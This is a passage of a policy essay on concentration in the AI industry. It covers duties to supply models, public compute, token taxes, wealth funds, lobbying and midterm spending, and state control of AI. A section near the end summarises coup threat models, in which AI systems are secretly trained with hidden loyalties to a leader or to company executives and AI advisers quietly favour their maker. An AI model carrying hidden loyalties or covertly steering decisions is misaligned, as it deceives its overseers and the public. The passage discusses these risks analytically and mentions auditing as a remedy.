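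Such a rule would have to cover the developer's own products. Suppose OpenAI sold a coding tool for $20 a month and charged every other company $18 for the tokens that one user of such a tool needs each month. A rival that spent another $5 per user would lose $3 on each customer if it matched OpenAI's price, even though it paid the same published rate as everyone else. A regulator would have to check that OpenAI's own tool would still cover its costs if OpenAI paid $18 for the same tokens.

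OpenAI's dispute with Cursor is an example of a refusal to supply. On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the company on 12 November. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives the reasons. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. xAI had trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's models, which those terms forbid.

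Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that users could still have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Anthropic also offered more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Because Cursor had several good suppliers, losing one was a nuisance, but it would have been far worse if OpenAI had been the only developer of strong models.

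In the end Cursor did not lose access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI extended the deadline and on 2 December signed a new agreement that gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement includes stronger protections against misuse, but the companies haven't disclosed details. TechCrunch guesses, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public and that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centres, as Anthropic does. Whatever the real reasons for the agreement, SpaceX had a lot to offer, and most start-ups in Cursor's position would have much less.

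Anthropic cut off competitors before OpenAI did. AI Central reports that in June 2025 Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and that two months later Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access. Refusals like these can discourage concentration, because a coding tool is worth less to a rich buyer if other developers will stop supplying it with models. A duty to supply would remove that deterrent, and in Cursor's case it would have protected one of the world's richest companies.

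Any such duty would need an exception for customers that may misuse a model. To keep developers from abusing the exception, a law could require specific, documented reasons for a refusal and let the customer appeal. Some cases would still be hard to settle because a developer can have both safety and commercial motives, as OpenAI did when it complained about distillation. Investors would object if the regulated price covered only the cost of running a model. The price would have to cover development too, and a regulator would find it hard to tell necessary experiments from waste.

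A settlement with the American telephone monopoly offers some evidence that a duty to share can work. In 1956 the Bell System agreed to license its existing patents to other American companies for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that this increased innovation by other companies, especially young and small ones, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell still controlled the market. The case is also an imperfect guide to AI, because every customer of an AI model uses computing power, while sharing a patent costs nothing extra.

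### Public compute

A duty to supply does little for customers who can't pay, but governments can provide them with computing power free or below cost. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India all have programmes that do this.

| Programme | Capacity | Main users | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Time on existing government machines, plus donated cloud credits | Researchers and students, with over 400 research teams by mid-2025 | A federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years; the pilot began with much less |
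| EU AI Factories | 19 sites chosen by late 2025; the largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 AI chips | Start-ups, small firms and researchers | About €10 billion for AI and other supercomputing, 2021 to 2027 |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 AI chips in Isambard-AI, plus a smaller machine | Researchers and some small firms | £225 million for Isambard-AI |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 AI chips by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers and students | About $1.2 billion over five years, including other AI projects |

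These sums are small by the standards of the industry. Reflection, a start-up that develops open models, agreed in June 2026 to rent chips from SpaceX's AI division for $150 million a month until the end of 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). At that rate, the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget would last eight months, the proposed American budget about 17 months, and the money for Isambard-AI about two months. Reflection isn't one of the leading developers. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a rate that would use up India's whole budget in nine days.

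The European Commission has a more ambitious plan for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, supported by a €20 billion fund. Even if each chip were worth two H100s, all five together would have the equivalent of 1 million H100s, well below the 1.74 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Governments could buy enough chips to compete at the frontier, but none of these four programmes is nearly large enough.

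Public compute can do much more for ordinary users and smaller developers. The Indian programme charges about 65 rupees, or 75 cents, for an hour on one chip. At that price, a start-up with $30,000 could rent a chip for 40,000 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at a market price of $3. The programme therefore makes access to chips depend less on wealth, and it takes nothing away from large companies as long as officials can get additional chips. If chips are sold out, government purchases raise the price for everyone else.

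Huang and Manning suggest giving every citizen and organisation, not only selected projects, a basic allocation of compute, as with a public utility. India's capacity gives a sense of the scale this would need. Its 38,000 chips can run for about 333 million hours a year, or 14 minutes on one chip for each of its 1.45 billion people. Huang and Manning also propose that developers charge lower prices in poorer regions. This would cost governments nothing, but it works only if customers in rich countries can't buy through an account in a poor one.

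When a programme can't serve everyone, officials have to choose which projects get compute. The Indian government gave one start-up, Sarvam, the use of 4,096 H100s, more than a tenth of its programme's chips, for about six months to train a model for Indian languages. Such decisions direct compute to projects that the market might not fund, but they also make officials responsible for judging which companies are likely to succeed. The American pilot is meant to widen access, but it depends partly on companies that already control much of the supply. Nvidia and Microsoft donated about $50 million in services to it.

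Some evidence suggests that public compute produces useful models. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers used a French public supercomputer to build BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and published its weights. BLOOM gave many academics their first chance to study a model of that size, but it never matched the best commercial ones. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of the four programmes has narrowed the gap between rich and poor users. Public compute also does not spread ownership, and much of the money spent on it goes to Nvidia.

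### Token taxes

Governments could pay for larger programmes by taxing AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should give priority to studying a token tax, which is a charge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. They worry that governments will lose revenue if AI replaces workers, because most taxes fall on wages. They use a formula for the largest share of national income that a tax on labour can raise:

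(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, the maximum tax revenue falls from 46% of national income to 18%. The formula shows why governments may need another source of revenue if capital's share rises, but it doesn't show that AI will cause that rise.

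With a 10% token tax, a company that sells $1 worth of tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lives. Kenya could therefore tax its residents' use of an American model, even if every chip involved was in the United States. A developer could not avoid the tax by moving its servers to a tax haven. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

Irwin and colleagues would tax final consumption but not business use, to avoid discouraging investment. This exemption greatly limits the tax's effect on concentration. A person with a $20 subscription would pay $2, while a hedge fund that spent $2 million on tokens for its trading agents would apparently pay nothing. Even if the tax covered both, the fund's budget would still be 100,000 times the subscriber's. The tax could reduce inequality only through how the government spent the revenue, for example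 by paying for access for people who can't afford it.

### Who would pay a token tax, and who could avoid it

The company that pays a tax to the government doesn't necessarily bear its cost. Let s be the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which customers cut back. In a competitive market, customers bear roughly s/(s + d) of a small tax. If s is 2 and d is 1, customers bear two-thirds of it. When chips are sold out, sellers can't easily change how much they supply, so s is close to zero and sellers bear most of the tax. In the long run s is probably much higher, because investors can build fewer data centres.

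Taxes on digital services suggest that companies will try to pass the cost of a tax on to their customers. After Britain introduced a 2% tax on some of the revenue from these services in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could exclude people who can barely afford AI now, and they call for economic modelling of this effect. A tax set as a percentage of the price would at least add nothing to free plans.

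A company could avoid the tax by reporting fewer tokens than it sold. It could also hide reasoning tokens that customers never see, or charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers independently check the reported token count. If that failed, the government would tax the company on the average number of tokens that such a model uses. Suppose a model normally uses 2,000 tokens per request at $50 per million, and its developer reports only 500. For a million requests, a 10% tax would raise $2,500 on the reported number and $10,000 on the average. As a last resort, auditors could examine how the model produced its answers.

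Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable, but they write that the first two checks are unsolved problems, so today an auditor would need access to the inside of the model. They may be making the task harder than necessary, because if the tax is a percentage of the bill, an authority can check what customers paid without counting tokens. The European Union has charged value-added tax on digital services according to the customer's location since 2015, so a government could apply a higher rate to AI. Counting tokens would still matter for products that bundle AI with other services, since the seller could claim that almost none of the price was for AI.

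Companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware don't buy tokens, so a tax on sales would miss them. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips and hardware and recording how companies use them. The gap would matter mainly if the tax covered business use, which they want to exempt. Large companies can afford their own servers much more easily than households can, so self-hosting would be another advantage of wealth.

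A tax on computation would be harder to escape this way, because it would charge for each arithmetic operation a chip performs, whoever owns the chip. Irwin and colleagues object that if a developer halves the computation needed for 1,000 tokens, the tax halves too, although the tokens replace just as much human work. This is a good objection if the aim is to make up for lost taxes on wages. For limiting concentration, a tax on computation has the advantage of covering training and internal use, which a token tax leaves out. But it would also give companies a reason to build their data centres abroad.

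Small countries may not be free to introduce either tax. In June 2025 Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries such as the European Union would be harder to pressure. No government appears to have introduced a token tax, so there is no direct evidence of how much one would raise or who would bear it.

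### Public stakes and wealth funds

A government can also own part of the AI industry. Huang and Manning's national fund could get shares through taxes on AI profits, from companies that used publicly funded research, or in return for tax credits or a regulatory approval. They prefer such measures to cash benefits alone because owners of capital keep receiving income from it, while people who rely on benefits depend on a government continuing to pay them.

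Norway's oil fund shows that a state can turn private profits into lasting public wealth. But Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because companies can't move the oil. An AI company can move its headquarters and patents much more easily, although its data centres would have to stay. Huang and Manning also mention government bonds that would let citizens invest in AI. People without savings couldn't buy them, so the bonds would do less for the poor than a fund that belongs to everyone.

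Who bears the cost depends on how the fund gets its shares. If it buys them at the market price, taxpayers provide the money and carry the risk. If companies issue new shares to it for free, existing owners pay. For example, a founder's 40% stake would fall to 36% if the company issued the fund enough new shares to hold a tenth of the enlarged total. Investors who expect this dilution may put less money into new companies.

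Public ownership of this kind is already possible in the United States. In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the deal spread ownership of the company more than control over it.

SpaceX and xAI had a combined value of $1.25 trillion when they merged, according to AI Central. A fund holding a tenth of that would have $125 billion, or about $370 for each of 340 million Americans. If it paid out 3% a year, roughly what Norway's rules allow, each person would receive $11 a year, which would not cover one month of a $20 subscription.

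Alaska's oil fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, but fewer than 750,000 people live there. A national fund that paid out 3% of its value each year would need about $11 trillion to pay every American the same amount. It could reach that size only if AI companies became far more valuable, or if the fund also held large stakes in the rest of the economy.

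## Whether wealth shapes the rules, and whether the state becomes the new concentration

A wealth fund large enough to matter would need a new law, and so would most of the stronger controls on AI companies. The companies can spend money to stop or weaken such laws. If the companies fail, the officials who apply the laws gain power over who may use AI, and may misuse that power. Both problems affect every control, from chip licences to public compute.

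### How companies influence their regulators

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual result of regulation, because a few companies each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter standard of proof, which requires showing that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended and caused the change. Lobbying followed by a favourable decision doesn't meet this standard on its own, since officials may have agreed with the company from the start.

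Lobbying and campaign money are the most visible routes to influence, but companies also gain influence by knowing things that officials don't. An agency that wants to find out what an unreleased model can do needs access and explanations from the developer. Officials who rely on the developer in this way may gradually come to see the risks as it does, without anyone paying them.

People also move between government and industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* reports that Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, later led AI policy work at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, joined the same firm. These moves can help government and industry understand each other, but an official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend a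 potential employer.

Governments depend on AI companies as suppliers too. An army that builds its systems around one company's model will find it hard to punish that company. Dozens of AI-focused defence companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and their spending rose over 60% in a year, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026). But the Defense Department's ban on Anthropic's technology shows that this dependence has limits.

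Some companies and executives have also paid for things the president wants. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money to rebuild the White House ballroom, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee.

### Lobbying in 2025 and 2026

American companies have to report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. Anthropic's filings, collected by LegiList, show $250,000 for the last quarter of 2024 and about $3.1 million for 2025. In the first three quarters of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, $1.97 million and $2.11 million, while OpenAI spent about $1 million, $1.2 million and $1.53 million. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and its 2026 spending had passed that total by September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron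 USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

Older technology companies still spend more. Raw Story reports that Alphabet spent $16.62 million and Microsoft $10.1 million in 2025. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026).

Industry totals are less exact than these filings suggest. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, but the three companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law while the other two use the one in lobbying law. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously explain why POGO's total is higher.

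Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025. But many of them represent customers or universities, whose interests can differ from those of AI developers. Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted only lobbyists paid for by Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It found 324 in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

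These costs are tiny for the companies. Anthropic takes in $2.11 million in about 37 minutes at the annual rate of $30 billion it reached early in 2026. The possible gains are much larger. The 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department approved for China would sell for about $26 billion at $30,000 each. If lobbying had raised the chance of approval by one percentage point, the expected extra sales would have been $264 million, 44 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025.

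It is harder to tell whether the lobbying worked. Lau and colleagues report that the government agreed to H200 sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had become close to Trump. This fits the theory of capture, but Trump also wanted other countries to use American technology and had tied approval to a fee. House Democrats have opened an investigation into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, though the investigation is not evidence that they did.

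Anthropic's experience, by contrast, suggests that money and access don't guarantee protection. The company outspent OpenAI on lobbying in every quarter of 2026 for which figures exist. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That same quarter, the department forced Anthropic's two best models off the market, though it withdrew the restrictions within three weeks.

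### What the AI committees won in November 2026

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans. Public First wants stricter safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

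The table compares their results, using figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

These figures show that the group that wanted more regulation spent more, which contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But both networks got most of their money from people in technology, so their rivalry doesn't mean that ordinary voters were represented by an equally well-funded group.

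Leading the Future's higher success rate partly reflects its choice of races, since many of its candidates were in safe seats. Such rates can be misleading, as with Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, which claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing candidates.

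Crypto and AI groups did badly in the competitive general-election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve such races with a result by the next morning, and the side these groups supported had lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of this on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the totals are weak evidence about AI money. White lists spending by AI groups in nine of the twelve races, which adds up to about $7.6 million for losing sides and $2.5 million for winning ones. The AI groups' largest loss was in South Carolina, where they spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham.

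The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also lost funding over the race when Brockman, after protests from OpenAI employees, backed out of giving it another $25 million.

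Elon Musk spent about four times as much as the two networks combined. El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026) bases its figure on disclosed donations since January 2025. About $224 million went to Texas, where his Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, lost by 12 points. Musk was supporting Republicans in general, so his losses are better evidence about the power of a large fortune than about AI policy.

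### Why these results prove little about influence

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a strong national swing to the Democrats in the election. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost by more without the money. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing them with similar candidates who received none.

The number of races is also small. If money had no effect and every competitive race were a coin toss, a group would lose at least nine of twelve about 7% of the time. A national swing makes such a result more likely because it moves many races in the same direction.

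Most of the AI money went to primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on them, while only 5% of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Money may matter more in primaries because few people vote in them and, in a safe district, the winner will almost certainly enter Congress. A committee can also influence candidates it never spends against. A politician who saw millions spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and election results will not show that influence. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the committee plans to spend again in 2028.

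Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee the candidate's support, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Capture depends on which laws Congress passes or fails to pass, and the new Congress has not yet met.

Blocking a law takes less influence than passing one. In the Senate, 41 members can stop most bills, and a president can veto those that pass Congress. A company that wants to prevent controls therefore starts with an advantage over citizens who want new ones. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues that rich people outbid everyone else for political influence, and that only collective action can counter this. The midterms offer some support for the claim about collective action, since voters rejected AI data centres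 in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a data centre near someone's home attracts far more attention than the performance threshold in a chip rule, so lobbyists may meet little opposition when they try to change the threshold.

If the industry blocks new laws, it may still face government control. Officials will keep their existing powers, including the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, without the published standards and appeals that a new law could add.

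### When officials control the best AI

A government that can refuse a model to private buyers also decides whether its own agencies may use it. If the agencies keep access and everyone else loses it, AI capability becomes more concentrated in the state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme danger, a coup. They warn about AI systems loyal to a leader personally, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

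Leaders who want to break the law need help from people who can refuse, such as soldiers and civil servants. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten people, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%.

80,000 Hours describes several ways someone could gain control of military AI. Officials could order its developers to train it to obey the head of state instead of the law. A company could secretly make the systems loyal to its own executives, and tests might not reveal this. An attacker with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable many systems at once. Officials and companies could also work together to gain control. 80,000 Hours imagines a scenario in which the US government merges all American AI development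 under a council of officials and company executives. The largest company supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour that company, so a private firm shapes the decisions of a state that appears powerful.

These scenarios are forecasts. 80,000 Hours admits that they may sound far-fetched and notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The danger depends on AI systems that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and on one group leading by enough that no one else can detect or resist what it does. Today several developers have similar models, and people still command armies. The argument is a good reason to be careful about laws that would remove these present conditions, but a weaker reason to oppose a temporary limit on one cyber model.

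### A single allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much larger role for governments. Developers would need approval for the largest training runs, an international agency would inspect countries' rules, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also set up a joint project with companies to train frontier models. They would start with a pilot, gradually increase investment, and then merge the remaining projects into it.

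The last step would end competition within the alliance to build frontier models. The five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were all American. Treating their compute as a market gives a concentration index of about 2,200, equivalent to 4.5 developers of equal size. Merging them would raise the index to 10,000, its value for a monopoly.

Belfield expects a joint project to be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. Several governments would share control, so one president could not easily use it alone. Belfield also expects frontier training to cost so much that only the richest companies and states could afford it, which would leave a handful of private projects as the alternative to a joint one. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less attractive if more efficient methods kept training affordable. Chinese developers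 have succeeded with far fewer chips, which suggests that this is possible, at least for models a few months behind the frontier.

If there are several developers, a customer refused by one can go to another, and researchers can compare their models for signs of tampering. A single project would have to provide substitutes for both, such as a right of appeal for refused customers and outside testing of its models. It would also end the competition that has pushed prices down.

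### Elections and dispersed ownership as checks

Supporters of public control point out that voters can remove a government. In November 2026, Americans replaced the majorities in both houses of Congress, whereas OpenAI's customers cannot replace its board. Each adult has one vote regardless of wealth, while shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. Governments must also follow constitutions, answer to courts and legislatures, and usually give reasons for refusing a licence.

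Elections are a slow check, however. The suspension of Fable 5 began and ended more than four months before the midterms, and the president who approved of the government's approach remains in office. Foreign customers who lost the model can't vote in American elections.

Milton Friedman took the opposite view in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), arguing that when economic power is separate from political power, each can limit the other. Critics of a government can find a private employer or patron, whereas a state that owns everything can silence them. Examples from AI give this argument some support. Anthropic could sue the Defense Department because it was a private company with its own money. Open-weight models also limit what officials can do, because nobody can recall them.

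This argument is strongest when ownership is dispersed. With five developers and one dominant chip designer, officials have only a few companies to influence. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 during a personal and security scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors. A president who can influence who runs the main supplier of AI chips doesn't need to nationalise it. Friedman's case for private ownership is therefore also a case against letting a few companies own most of the industry.

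### Limits on officials' discretion

A government can keep the power to stop a dangerous model while making that power harder to abuse. The table lists five common safeguards and the extent to which the United States had each in place when it limited access to models in the summer of 2026.

| Safeguard | In the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Court review | Absent in practice; no judge examined the June letter, and the law limits challenges to export decisions |
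| Published criteria | Absent; Anthropic had no public standard to meet, and the later review framework was secret |
| Legislative oversight | Absent beforehand; Congress had passed no law on who may use a model |
| Several approving bodies | Absent for the letter, which Commerce could impose and lift; the voluntary review involves several agencies |
| Independent auditors | Partly present; outsiders tested Fable 5 before release, but nobody independent published a review of the decision to suspend it |

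Court review can work quickly enough if the law sets a deadline. An emergency order that expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it would have let Commerce act on 12 June but forced it to defend its evidence by 26 June. The judge could have heard secret evidence in private. Courts tend to defer to the executive on national security, so a judge would be more likely to catch a weak or political case than a mistaken technical judgement.

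Published criteria make favouritism easier to see. If the rule is that any hospital meeting certain security standards can use a model, a hospital that meets them and is refused can show that the rule was broken.

Requiring several bodies to agree makes political favoritism less likely to succeed but wrongful refusals more likely. Suppose each of three agencies has a 10% chance of approving a partner for political reasons. If all three must approve and they act independently, the chance of such a partner getting through falls to 0.1%. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a deserving applicant, at least one will do so 27% of the time. Agencies that answer to the same president aren't independent, so a court or a body with members from both parties would add more protection than a third department.

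Auditors can check governments as well as companies. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with an unreported training run, but doesn't reveal what it is computing. The same method could show whether a state laboratory was training a model it hadn't disclosed. To find secret loyalties, auditors would have to examine the models themselves, and 80,000 Hours considers such audits one of the more promising remedies. An auditor who depends on the company or agency for future work has a reason to be lenient, so someone else should choose and pay the auditor.

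Congress can investigate after the event. According to Lau and colleagues, its new Democratic leaders plan to examine the government's chip export decisions, AI companies' disclosure of accidents, and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Companies are preparing for these investigations. Nvidia, for example, sought out Democratic lobbyists before Huang was due to testify in December. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information, Defense Daily reports. Many AI companies sell to the government, so the White House may learn what investigators have requested before they receive it.
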